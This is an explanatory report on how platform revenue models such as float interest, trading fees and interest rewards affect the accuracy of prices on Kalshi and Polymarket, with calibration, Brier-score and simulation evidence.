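# When an information platform's revenue model degrades the accuracy of its signals

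## Signals, accuracy and the operator's income

An information platform is a service whose output people use to learn something about the world. This report calls that output a "signal". It can be a price on a stock exchange or a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. It can also be a ranking in a search engine or social media feed, or an answer from an AI assistant. The "operator" is the company that runs the platform, sets its rules and collects its income. Hardly anyone pays an operator specifically for accuracy. Its income comes from deposits, trades, data, advertisements or subscriptions, and operators design their platforms with that income in mind. The design that earns the most doesn't necessarily inform people best.

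Prediction markets are the easiest place to start because their forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Americans bet openly on elections on New York's curb exchanges from the 1880s to the 1940s, and the University of Iowa ran a small academic market on the 1988 presidential race. The two large exchanges today are Kalshi, which received a licence from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, the federal derivatives regulator) in 2020, and Polymarket, which grew on a blockchain outside US regulation and now also runs a US platform.

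### Why a price can stand for a probability

The standard contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on an interest rate cut trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance of a cut at 40% expects to collect 40 cents on average and has reason to buy, while one who puts it at 20% has reason to sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026) therefore gives newcomers the usual reading, that a price of 30 cents means traders see a 30% chance.

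The word "balance" hides an assumption about how much each trader buys. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when the resting price equals the traders' average belief. Let π be the price, q a trader's belief and y the trader's wealth. A trader with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same, buys

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

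contracts, and sells if the number is negative. Demand rises in a straight line with the gap between belief and price. If wealth has nothing to do with belief, the gaps cancel exactly when π is the mean of q. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is a wealth-weighted average instead, which may be an improvement where people got rich by being right.

Other attitudes to risk bend the line. The economist Charles Manski took the extreme case of risk-neutral traders who stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents a seller risks 67 cents per contract and a buyer only 33, so the same wealth buys twice as many contracts as it sells, and the market clears only with two sellers for every buyer. The price then marks the 67th percentile of beliefs. In that world, as Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, restate the result, a price p fits any average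 belief from p² to 2p − p². For 30 cents that means anything from 9% to 51%, which would make the price nearly useless. Wolfers and Zitzewitz answer that real traders are more cautious and their beliefs less scattered. With beliefs spread over ten percentage points, they found that price and average belief usually differ by less than one point, and by most near the ends of the scale. (A contract that settles years away adds a further complication, since it ties up the buyer's money in the meantime.)

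Even so, a market price does not measure public opinion as a poll does. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analysed anonymised records that Kalshi supplied for its 2024 election markets. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, while the price favoured Donald Trump throughout. A small group of frequent traders set the price. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of volume, and the politics of their home districts did not predict which side they took.

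### Makers, takers and the order book

Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract on April's inflation figure, which the government published on 13 May 2025. Yes paid $1 if monthly inflation exceeded 0.3%. On 7 May, a visitor could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. The two prices add up to $1.04 because different traders set them. Yes and No together always pay $1, so a trader who offers to buy Yes for 28 cents is also offering to sell No for 72 cents.

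The list of such standing offers is the order book. A trader who posts an offer and waits is a maker, and a trader who accepts an existing offer is a taker. A visitor who thought 32 cents was too much could have posted a bid of 30, which would have lowered the price of No to 70 cents, but perhaps no one would have accepted it. The gap between 28 and 32 is the bid-ask spread, and the signal lies somewhere inside it. Kalshi's page showed the last trade, at 28 cents, as "28%", although nobody could have bought Yes immediately for less than 32 cents. About $34 would have bought everything on offer at 32 cents, and about $3,300 more was on sale at 33 cents.

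Posting an offer is riskier than accepting one. In Gerlacher and Cohen's example, a trader has an offer standing on a basketball game when news breaks that a star player is injured. Whoever sees the news first accepts the outdated offer, and the maker, who posted it, loses money. Economists call this adverse selection. Makers therefore want compensation, which exchanges provide through lower fees, rebates and faster access to data. Other traders' mistakes also compensate them. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No, and that makers' gains from this cover their losses to better-informed traders. In effect, the traders who overbet on Yes help fund prices that everyone else can see for free.

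### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, contracts that trade at 62 cents should pay out about 62% of the time (Le 2026). In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration depends heavily on the subject. Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather.

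The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two events are forecast at 0.9 and 0.6, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so the score is their average, 0.185. If only the second had happened, the squared gaps would have been 0.81 and 0.16, and the score 0.485. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses as the baseline for random guessing when it applies the score to AI models.

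*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the score, adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its numbers run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. Its example shows why calibration is not enough. It rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which told wet periods from dry ones with some success, scored 0.19.

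Brier also wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system". His has that property. If you believe the chance is q and you report p, your expected score (on the modern scale) is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and the only way to make it as small as possible is to report p = q. Honesty is the best strategy. An operator's income comes with no such proof.

Brier scores are comparable only when they cover the same questions. Kalshi's prices scored 0.182 in the seven battleground states of 2024 but 0.041 over all 56 state and district contests, most of which were never in doubt. Scores based on a few outcomes are also weak evidence of accuracy. For the last month of the national race, Crane and Strumpf give Polymarket a score of 0.166, Kalshi 0.185 and the three leading poll-based models between 0.241 and 0.252, but these all depend on one result. Polymarket's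 average price for Trump was 59.5 cents, and a steady forecast at that level would have scored about 0.35 had Harris won, much worse than the 0.25 for a model that stayed at 50%. The battleground states add little independent evidence, since Trump won all seven. In nineteen Senate races, Kalshi and the poll model FiveThirtyEight scored similarly, at 0.090 and 0.094.

### Signals that no event settles

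Because a share price never resolves to 1 or 0, researchers study how quickly and closely trading brings it into line with what is known, a process called price discovery. Search results can be checked against what the searcher was looking for, but someone has to judge the match.

Accuracy is harder to measure in feeds, because there is no single correct order in which to show a person's friends, news and jokes. A ranking can be judged by the reliability of the sources it puts near the top, or by how well it matches what users say they want when asked, as opposed to what they click on. These measures can give different results, since people may sincerely want unreliable sources.

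Researchers can directly check the accuracy of only some chatbot answers. They can mark a response right or wrong when the question has a known answer. For other questions, like which laptop to buy, the practical test is to change a detail that should not matter, such as the user's stated opinion or the presence of a sponsor, and see whether the answer changes.

### Where the money comes from

| Income | What the operator earns it on | What makes it grow |
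|---|---|---|
| Float | Interest on customers' money that the platform holds | Balances that stay put |
| Trading fees | A charge on each trade, usually higher for takers | Turnover |
| Data sales | Access to prices and order books, at a higher price for faster versions | Traders who cannot afford to be slower than their rivals |
| Advertising | Users' attention, or their clicks on paid links | Time spent and clicks |
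| Subscriptions | A flat payment per month or year | Customers who keep renewing |
| Usage charges | A payment per unit of use, such as the amount of text an AI model reads and writes | More use |

Polymarket told CNBC in November 2026 that its revenue was running above $1.8 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026). Fees on individual trades are small. Gerlacher and Cohen report that takers in Kalshi's market on US petrol prices pay between 7 cents and $1.75 per 100 contracts, and makers pay between 2 and 44 cents.

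The people who read a platform's signals often don't pay for them. Kalshi has claimed that 70% of its site's visitors look at the odds without trading, though no outsider has confirmed the figure. If it is roughly right, most visitors pay no trading fees, and a design change that annoyed only those readers would cost Kalshi little revenue.

### When income and accuracy conflict

The following scheme is only a way to organise and compare the cases, not a published result. Suppose an operator can choose among several designs, each with its own income and signal accuracy, and picks the one with the highest income. That choice need not reduce accuracy. For example, a change that cuts delays on an exchange can bring in more traders and also make the price more accurate. Income and accuracy conflict only where a change that raises one lowers the other.

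The risk of losing users restrains an operator from reducing accuracy, but only if users can see the reduction. In a hypothetical example, a change raises income per user by 10% but makes the signal less accurate, and 15% of users would leave if they noticed. If all of those users notice, total income falls to 93.5% of its previous level (1.10 × 0.85), and the operator drops the idea. If only a third of them notice, 5% of users leave, total income rises to 104.5% of its previous level, and the operator makes the change.

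Even in prediction markets, where every contract settles, a single reader will rarely notice a fall in accuracy. One failed 75-cent contract does not show that the price was wrong. To tell a true frequency of 75% from the 89% that Le found in politics, a reader would need to follow roughly fifty independent contracts at that price. Researchers with the full trading record can do this. Users of a feed or a chatbot have no settlement date at which to check what they were told.

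To show that a revenue model has degraded a signal, a case has to establish that the operator's income depends on some feature of the design, that this feature changes the signal, and that a more accurate design was available. PredictIt, an academic exchange, caps each trader at $850 per contract. Its prices in the national race scored 0.219, clearly worse than those of the uncapped markets, so the cap plausibly hurt the signal, and the uncapped markets show that a better design was available. But the cap is tied to the small scale on which the regulator tolerates PredictIt, and it limits the trading that earns fees, so the operator's income was not the reason for the worse signal.

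The third condition is the one people skip, and it needs care because income also pays for the signal to exist. A design that would be more accurate but could not cover its costs is not really available. In 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, made a related argument about traders. Research costs money. If prices already reflected everything researchers could learn, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then reflect nothing. So a market settles at a point where prices are informative enough to be useful and wrong enough to reward the people who correct them. In their model the share of the learnable information that shows up in the price (strictly, the squared correlation between the two) works out as

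1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where c is the cost of the research, a is traders' aversion to risk, and n is how large the learnable part of the asset's value is relative to the unlearnable part. With n = 1 and ac = 0.1 the price captures 78% of what there is to learn. Double the cost and it captures 51%.

In the formula, a charge that every informed trader must pay, such as a fee for market data, has the same effect as a rise in c and makes the price less informative. The amount of random trading does not appear in the formula. When more people trade on a whim, research becomes more profitable, more traders buy it, and the price ends up as informative as before. On this reasoning, an exchange with many gamblers can still have informative prices. The result assumes that anyone can buy the research at the same cost, which is optimistic.

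The evidence on how much trading a market needs to produce accurate prices is mixed. Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House of Representatives districts, which drew only $236,000 in total. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for those districts were more accurate than the market's, with an error score of 0.192 against 0.241. Crane and Strumpf think thin trading is the likely cause but concede that the sample is too small to rule out a bad week. Bürgi and colleagues sorted 46,282 Kalshi contracts into fifths by volume and found that prices differed systematically from win rates in all five. The lowest-volume fifth was the least accurate, but more volume brought no clear improvement among the other four. An operator that defends a lucrative design by pointing to the trading it attracts therefore still has to show that prices became more accurate.

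## Interest on traders' deposits and the prices of long-dated forecasts

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket pay for their bets in full upfront. When one person buys Yes at 50 cents and another buys No at 50 cents, the platform holds their dollar until the event settles. A basketball game settles in an evening, but the 2028 presidential election takes years. The money held is the platform's float, and someone can earn interest on it. If traders get none of that interest, the prices of distant events move away from the probabilities traders assign to them.

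Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, explains why the prices of long-dated forecasts can be inaccurate, using the example of a trader who thinks a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of paying out. The trader expects to gain 10 cents per contract, whether it settles tomorrow or in five years. But over five years, 50 cents in a bond paying 4% would grow by nearly 11 cents, with no risk of losing the stake. The trader therefore buys the contract if it settles soon and the bond if it doesn't. If the trader buys the bond, the contract's price stays at 50 cents and doesn't reflect what the trader knows.

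### The cheaper side of the bet

The economist Werner Antweiler argued in 2012, in work that Maresca restates, that buyers of Yes and buyers of No do not stay away in equal numbers. A Yes contract at 20 cents ties up 20 cents, while the matching No contract ties up 80. If both sides stayed away equally, the price would respond slowly to news but would not lean in either direction.

Suppose traders agree that an event has a 20% chance, settlement is two years off, and deposits earn no interest while money elsewhere would grow by 8% in that time. A Yes share, which pays $1 if the event happens, returns 20 cents on average. It is worth buying at 18.5 cents or less, because 18.5 cents invested elsewhere would grow to 20. A No share returns 80 cents on average and is worth buying at 74 cents or less, which means a Yes price of 26 cents or more. Nobody has a reason to trade between 18.5 and 26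 cents, so the Yes price can stay up to 6 cents too high but only 1.5 cents too low.

The general version is short. Let q be a trader's belief, θ the growth of money elsewhere over the life of the contract, and ψ = θ/(1 + θ). In Antweiler's model the range of prices at which the trader does nothing runs from

q(1 − ψ) to q(1 − ψ) + ψ,

and its midpoint is q + ψ(0.5 − q). The midpoint is always nearer to 50% than q is. A longer wait moves it further, and so does a more extreme belief.

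Real traders disagree, and the same arithmetic determines how many buy Yes and how many buy No. At a price of 20 cents, anyone who puts the chance above 21.6% buys Yes, but only people who put it below 13.6% buy No. If beliefs are spread evenly around 20%, Yes has more buyers, and the price has to rise to about 22 cents before the two sides match.

That error is modest, but it grows if traders could earn more elsewhere. Maresca extended the model to include the stock market as an alternative and traders with different attitudes to risk. In this version, an event with a true chance of 5% trades at about 11.5 cents when settlement is two years away, about 6 points above traders' average belief. With four days to go, the error is 0.03 points.

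In 2013, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen reported field evidence from more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Prices matched win rates reasonably well when settlement was near. With more than 100 days to go, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points, with contracts on likely events too cheap and those on unlikely events too expensive. Page and Clemen's explanation differs slightly from Antweiler's. They reasoned that traders who value a future dollar less than a present one hold back most from expensive contracts, because those require the most money upfront.

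But not all of that error comes from waiting. When Maresca extended Page and Clemen's fitted curve to two years, it gave errors of more than 30 percentage points for events with a 5% or 95% chance, which is hard to believe. Gebele and Matthes (2026) also point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that the Intrade data make it difficult to separate the cost of waiting from the platform's other costs and from real uncertainty about the event.

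### Ninety-six cents for a certainty

Gebele and Matthes tried to isolate the cost of waiting by looking at contracts whose outcome was hardly in doubt. They write the price as

price = expected payoff × D(τ),

where τ is the time until the winner can collect and D is a discount factor no greater than 1. If traders want a return of r a year for locking up their money, D = e^(−rτ). At 4% for one year, D is 0.96.

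One example is a Polymarket contract that asked whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No traded at around 96 cents. A trader who put $1,000 into No would have made about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year. Even buyers who were certain of the outcome could have refused to pay more.

The formula cannot hold for both sides of a contract at once. Polymarket lets anyone turn a dollar into one Yes and one No, or exchange one of each for a dollar immediately. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and its contract settles in a year. The formula would price Yes and No at 48 cents each. Traders could then buy the pair for 96 cents and exchange it for a dollar the same day, which would quickly push the prices up until they added up to $1. So if one side trades below its probability, the other must trade above its own by the same amount. If No on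 the Second Coming costs 96 cents, Yes costs 4 cents, and a reader who treats that price as a probability would infer a 4% chance.

So the formula describes the favourite, the side that ties up more money. For an event that traders consider impossible, Antweiler's range for the Yes price runs from zero to ψ, which is also about 4 cents for a one-year contract at 4% interest. Prices stay near the top of that range only if someone is willing to buy Yes there, since every No share has a matching Yes share. Some buyers presumably enjoy the joke or the long odds, and others may hope to sell to someone who does. Gebele and Matthes suggest that this overpricing explains part of the favourite-longshot bias, in which buyers of unlikely outcomes lose a larger share of their stake.

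A four-point error is small for a reader who only wants to know which outcome is likelier, but large for one who wants to know the size of a remote risk. Gebele and Matthes's sample includes a contract on whether the United States will default on its debt by 2027. During the study period, insurance against such a default cost roughly 0.15% a year. A Yes price of 3 or 4 cents, which waiting costs alone could produce, would imply a risk many times greater.

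### How much of the error is waiting

To estimate D, Gebele and Matthes selected all Polymarket markets listed up to the end of 2025 that were open for at least two weeks and in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. For each length of time to settlement, they then took the highest prices in the sample, reasoning that these contracts carried the least real doubt, so the remaining gap to $1 was mostly compensation for waiting. Depending on how strictly they defined "highest", the gap implied an average return of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year.

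The main test used 154,298 daily prices of 90 cents or more, from 4,273 markets. For every additional 100 days until settlement, near-certain contracts traded about 1.7 cents further below what they eventually paid. When Gebele and Matthes corrected the prices for the wait until settlement, this effect shrank by 48%, 60% and 88% for the three returns, respectively. To check for overfitting, they also estimated the correction on some events and applied it to others, which removed between 56% and 93% of the effect.

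The 48% figure is the one to rely on, because it assumes a return of only 3.1%, less than the roughly 4% that Treasury bills have paid recently. A return of 6.9% needs some further explanation, such as fear that the platform might fail or settle the question wrongly. Even the highest contract prices may reflect some real doubt about the outcome, which would make the measured cost of waiting too high. Gebele and Matthes also left out markets in which the price later reversed sharply. Dropping these failed favourites makes the remaining ones look like better bets than they were at the time. Contracts with a year to run have more time to fail, so this selection may explain part of the horizon effect.

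If the discount exists because traders' money is locked up, it should grow when they can earn more elsewhere. Polymarket showed some sign of this before the November 2024 election, when implied returns on its 90-day contracts were weakly correlated (0.30) with rates on Aave, a service for lending cryptocurrency. That correlation faded after the election, and the correlation with Treasury yields was weak throughout.

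Contracts whose outcome is already known provide a cleaner test. One was on whether Russia would capture the railway station in the Ukrainian town of Kostyantynivka by 31 August 2025. By the morning of 1 September the answer was known to be no, but the market had not formally settled. Holders of No sold at 99.9 cents to get their money a little sooner. The most active buyer that Gebele and Matthes identified in trades of this kind made about $23,600 from about 35,000 of them, usually waiting about an hour. A tiny discount persisted even though nobody doubted the outcome.

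Locking up traders' deposits has only a small effect on overall accuracy. In the same data, Polymarket's Brier score was 0.032 for prices within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 for prices more than 180 days out. Correcting for the cost of waiting improved the second figure only to 0.106. The correction removed a fifth of the calibration error at that distance, but most of the Brier score came from uncertainty about the outcomes themselves. Lock-up distorts distant prices in a predictable direction, so a careful reader can partly correct for it.

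### Giving the money back early

Waiting costs traders less if they can get some of their money out before settlement. Polymarket allows this for events with several possible winners. Suppose a trader holds No on A and No on B in a race between candidates A, B and C. At least one of these contracts will pay, because A and B can't both win, and both will pay only if C wins. Polymarket therefore lets the trader exchange the pair for one dollar now plus a Yes on C.

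The more candidates a race has, the more money the exchange releases. Gebele and Matthes show that if a trader can hold No on m candidates who are nearly certain to lose, the average discount on those contracts falls from 1 − D to (1 − D)/m. With eight candidates, m can be as large as seven, so a 4-cent discount can shrink to about 0.6 cents. Actual prices roughly followed this pattern. Near-certain contracts in convertible markets traded closer to $1 than others at most points before settlement, and prices were closer in races with six to eight outcomes than in races with three to five. This is the study's most persuasive evidence that the platform's design affects the signal, because the contracts being compared traded on the same platform under otherwise similar conditions.

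Gebele and Matthes also compared Polymarket with Kalshi, which pays interest on positions. Kalshi's near-certain contracts traded closer to $1, and their prices depended less on the time left. That fits the theory, but the two platforms also differ in their users, fees, liquidity and settlement rules, so interest may not be the reason. Polymarket's discounts narrowed from late 2024, when many more people were trading, but it did not start paying holders until September 2025, so interest is unlikely to be the only cause of smaller discounts.

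### An experiment with artificial traders

Maresca measured the effect of interest in a simulated market. In each session, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model played ten traders with $10,000 each, half instructed to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. Each trader privately saw 200 random draws from an event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%, then traded for ten rounds. Afterwards, traders could put leftover cash into a safe asset earning 4% a year or a risky one earning 10% on average. Maresca varied whether the event settled in four days or two years, and whether contracts earned the safe rate before settlement, and ran each of the four combinations 100 times.

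| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final bid-ask spread (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Trading volume per session | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |

The longer wait made the final price 0.72 points less accurate, and interest removed about 83% of that loss. The traders' own estimates stayed closer to the truth than the price did, as the theory predicts. They knew the price was wrong but didn't think it was worth correcting. Interest increased participation much more than it improved accuracy. It also raised long-dated trading above the four-day level, though the spread stayed wide.

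The 83% is uncertain because it is a share of a small number, and the estimate behind it, 0.60 points, has a standard error of roughly 0.3. When Maresca repeated the analysis with the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer instead of the last trade, the effect of the longer wait on the final price fell to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, since 0.72 points is about a tenth of what the extended Antweiler model predicts. One suggested reason is that distant events are more uncertain in real markets, while the simulation held information constant. That explanation is incomplete, because less information should make prices vaguer but need not make them badly calibrated, and Page and Clemen measured calibration.

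There are better reasons to think that the simulation understates the effect among people. Maresca removed traders with low risk tolerance, whom waiting deterred most, because in pilot runs they mostly ignored the contracts and chose the outside investments. The remaining traders were given their information and had to respond in every round, whereas a person can forget that a market exists and has little reason to research a question when the bet doesn't pay. Earlier research has also found that language models price assets more rationally than people do, and a market without people who buy hopeless contracts for fun lacks the demand that keeps a 4-cent Yes at 4 cents. Maresca counters that rational traders should be especially sensitive to what their money could earn elsewhere, which would make the simulated effect larger. This argument has some force, but it doesn't address the removal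 of the most easily deterred traders.

### What the platforms pay

Kalshi introduced interest on cash and open positions on 10 October 2024. The announced rate was 4.05% and would move with the Federal Reserve's rates. The current rate is 3.50% for customers whose balance averages at least $250 over the month. Kalshi calculates interest each night on cash plus the market value of positions, so a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents earns interest on $250, not the $500 spent, if the price falls to 25 cents.

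Kalshi advertises the interest it pays on forecasts as a benefit to customers, who can hold positions longer while their balance grows. Customers can also earn 7% on positions in perpetual futures, under a promotion that will end once it has paid out $7 million. These contracts follow the price of an asset such as Bitcoin and never settle, so locking up money until settlement can't distort their prices. The higher rate makes sense as a way to win customers for a new product. The interest on forecasts may have had the same purpose, but it still helps accuracy.

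The rulebook of Kalshi's clearing house, Kalshi Klear, lets it invest customers' money in Treasury securities, government agency debt and similar assets that mature within two years. Klear "may pay interest" at a rate it chooses, and it keeps the rest of the investment profit. The $250 minimum therefore leaves Klear with all the income on small accounts. Kalshi does not publish the amount, and an older Kalshi help page on how the company makes money listed only trading fees.

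Polymarket pays a 4% annual reward on positions in selected markets, with the stated purpose of keeping "long-term pricing accurate". These markets have included the 2028 presidential race, control of Congress after the 2026 midterms, and whether leaders such as Putin or Netanyahu would leave office before 2027. Polymarket samples each position once an hour at a random moment. In its example, a trader holding 30,000 Yes at 53 cents and 10,000 No at 45 cents has $20,400 at stake and earns about 9 cents an hour, or $816 over a year. Polymarket funds the reward from its own treasury and can change the rate or cap the total. The rate was still 4% in December 2026.

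The example also shows a weakness in the reward, which traders earn on both Yes and No. Someone who buys equal numbers of each carries no risk on the event and collects 4%. Gebele and Matthes worry that cautious traders will prefer this to buying favourites in markets without a reward. Those favourites would then have to trade at a larger discount to attract buyers, making their prices less accurate. They have not clearly seen this in recent data. They also argue that the reward does least good in convertible markets, where traders can already get most of their money back early. Polymarket's list includes the many-candidate nomination races for 2028, the type of event for which it built conversion.

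### Who earns the interest on Polymarket's dollars

Polymarket's customers trade with tokens instead of bank deposits. Until April 2026 they used a version of USDC, a digital token that the company Circle promises to redeem for one dollar. Circle holds Treasuries and similar assets against its tokens and earns the interest on them, so it received the interest on the money Polymarket's customers had deposited. Polymarket's contracts held the USDC behind every open position, according to Wharton's Stevens Center's *USDC on Polygon*, and Polymarket was consistently the largest holder of that version of the token on its blockchain.

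Polymarket knew it was giving up the interest on traders' deposits. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket mulls own stablecoin for efficient use of USDC reserves* relays a CoinDesk report that the company was considering either issuing its own token or asking Circle for a share of the revenue. Circle has such a deal with the exchange Coinbase, which receives about half of the interest according to Sacra's *Circle shares 50% USDC interest with Coinbase*.

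On 28 April 2026, Polymarket moved its trading to its own token, pUSD. Having its own token does not by itself entitle Polymarket to the interest on the reserves. Each pUSD is a claim on one USDC, and the data provider DIA found that the token's vault held about $499 million of USDC on 2 October 2026, against about $497 million of pUSD in circulation. Circle still holds the Treasuries, so it receives the interest first. Payment Expert's *Polymarket to launch new stablecoin* (2026) noted before the launch that Polymarket had indicated no change to its reserves beyond the one-to-one backing. Polymarket's pUSD documentation explains how to convert the token but does not mention income on the reserves. DIA found no published audit or attestation of the reserves.

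It is therefore not publicly known who ultimately receives the income. Circle may keep all of it, subject to its deal with Coinbase, or may pay Polymarket a share under an undisclosed agreement.

The size of the income is easier to estimate. In the third quarter of 2026 Circle earned $657.6 million on an average of $73.3 billion of USDC, according to EconoTimes' *Circle Reports 8% Rise in Average USDC Circulation to $73.3 Billion* (2026). That is about 3.6% a year. Applied to $497 million of pUSD, it gives

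$497 million × 0.036 ≈ $18 million a year.

DefiLlama's *Polymarket USD (pUSD)* listed a circulation of $560 million earlier in the year, which would bring in about $20 million. Both figures may be too low, because some older types of position convert pUSD back into USDC when a trade opens, and the money behind them may not appear in the pUSD total.

Even so, $18 million is about 1% of Polymarket's revenue, which the company said was running at $1.8 billion a year in November. Paying 4% on the entire pUSD supply, not just on the listed markets, would cost about $20 million. If Polymarket receives all the interest, the net cost is about $2 million. If it receives none, the full $20 million comes out of its other income, and it is paying to correct a distortion that Circle profits from. Polymarket can afford the more accurate design in either case, and Kalshi has already adopted something close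 to it.

Before the rewards began, Polymarket paid no interest on traders' collateral, which made its long-dated prices less accurate. Protecting its own income is a poor explanation for this policy, since the interest did not go to Polymarket. An operator that earns its revenue from trading fees even has a reason to pay interest. In Maresca's simulation, interest raised trading in two-year contracts by 31%, and most of that extra volume would bring in money on a platform that charges for each trade.

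## Trading fees on Kalshi and Polymarket

A fee on each trade earns the operator money but discourages some people from trading, and the effect on the price depends on who stays away. Kalshi has charged takers since it opened in 2021. Polymarket's main exchange charged nothing until January 2026, then introduced fees one category at a time, so researchers can compare its markets before and after the fees began.

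### Who stays away

Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, starts with a market whose price is accurate when there are no fees. The price equals the traders' average belief, as in the logarithmic case that Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out, and Whelan assumes that beliefs scatter evenly around the true probability. Whelan then adds a fee of F per contract for buyers of both Yes and No.

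At a price of p, a fee of F raises the cost of Yes to p + F and the cost of No to 1 − p + F. A trader who puts the chance at q expects to gain from buying Yes only if q is above p + F, and from buying No only if q is below p − F. Traders whose estimates fall in between don't trade. Their estimates are the closest to the price, which is close to the truth, so the fee keeps out the best-informed traders.

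The price survives because the fee removes people from both sides. A trader with wealth y who still wants to trade buys

Yes: y(q − p − F) / ((p + F)(1 − p − F)) contracts, or

No: y(p − q − F) / ((p − F)(1 − p + F)) contracts.

The numerators are symmetric, so a trader five points above the price wants about as much Yes as a trader five points below it wants No. The denominators measure risk, and they differ noticeably only when the price is near 0 or 1 dollar. At a price of 10 cents and a fee of 1 cent, a buyer of Yes wants 16% fewer contracts than a buyer of No whose belief is equally far from the price. The price therefore has to fall a little below the true probability for demand on the two sides to match. In Whelan's numerical example, the drop approaches 15% for the least likely events, but a 15% drop from a 2% chance is only 0.3 percentage points.

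Buyers of longshots lose the largest share of their money to fees. Suppose an event has a 5% chance and Yes trades at 5 cents. With a one-cent fee, the buyer of Yes pays 6 cents for something worth 5, a loss of 17%. The buyer of No pays 96 cents for something worth 95, a loss of 1%. If the true probability is π and the fee is F, the buyer of Yes loses roughly F/(π + F) of the money spent. This produces a favourite-longshot bias in traders' returns even when the price is accurate and the average trader makes no mistake.

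The weak point is the assumption that beliefs are symmetric. The price stays accurate only because the more extreme opinions on the two sides cancel out, and Whelan doubts that they always will. If optimists about a candidate outnumber equally stubborn pessimists, the price will be too high, and the fee will have removed the moderates who would have pulled it back.

### Kalshi's formula

Kalshi charges takers 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, where p is the price in dollars.

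| Price | Fee per contract | Fee as a share of the price | Beliefs that make neither side worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.63 cents | 6.3% | 9.37% to 10.63% |
| 50 cents | 1.75 cents | 3.5% | 48.25% to 51.75% |
| 90 cents | 0.63 cents | 0.7% | 89.37% to 90.63% |

The fee is the same at 10 and 90 cents because those are the two sides of one contract, but the buyer at 10 cents stakes a ninth as much. Under the schedule Whelan describes, Kalshi also rounds the total fee on an order up to the next cent, so someone who buys a single 10-cent contract pays a one-cent fee, or 10% of the stake.

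The formula distorts longshot prices less than a flat fee does. Whelan calculates that a flat fee of 0.07/6 dollars, or 1.17 cents, would raise the same income if events were spread evenly over all probabilities. Le later applied the formula to actual Kalshi trades and found an average fee of 1.2 to 1.3 cents, so the comparison is realistic. In Whelan's example, the cheapest contracts trade about 3% below their true probability under the formula, and their buyers lose about 3.5% of their stake. Under a flat fee of one cent, the figures are 15% and 25%. Kalshi gave up little or no income by choosing the formula.

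Kalshi's fee is smaller where traders disagree less. In Whelan's example, beliefs are spread evenly from π − π(1 − π) to π + π(1 − π), so people disagree less about near-certainties than about toss-ups. Kalshi's fee therefore keeps out about 7% of potential traders at any price. A flat one-cent fee would keep out 4% of them at 50 cents and half of them at 2 cents.

The same set-up gives a rough estimate of the fee that would earn the most. Let r be the rate, which is 0.07 in Kalshi's formula. As r rises, fewer people trade and those who remain buy less, so volume falls roughly in proportion to (1 − r)². Fee income is then roughly proportional to r(1 − r)², which peaks when r is about a third. At that rate, an operator without competitors would charge more than 8 cents on a 50-cent contract and lose a third of its potential traders. The price of a toss-up would still be right if the two sides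 remained symmetric. Competition should hold the fee down. Whelan noted that the British exchanges Betfair and Smarkets took only 2% of winnings, while Kalshi's formula was equivalent to 7%.

That comparison was too harsh because it counted fees from both sides. Bürgi and colleagues, including Whelan, later reported that Kalshi charged only takers until April 2025. Charging one side halves the fee income, so the equivalent charge was 3.5% of winnings. The fees that Gerlacher and Cohen report for petrol-price contracts imply that makers now pay a quarter of the taker's rate, which raises the equivalent charge to about 4.4%.

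Charging only takers also changes who stays out, because a trader whose belief is close to the price can post an offer without paying a fee instead of leaving. In Bürgi and colleagues' model of Kalshi with this schedule, people with extreme beliefs became takers and people with moderate ones became makers, and those in the middle were willing to post offers on both sides. So the best-informed traders in Whelan's model need not leave the market, although they may wait a long time for someone to accept their offers.

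### Longshots that cost too much before any fee

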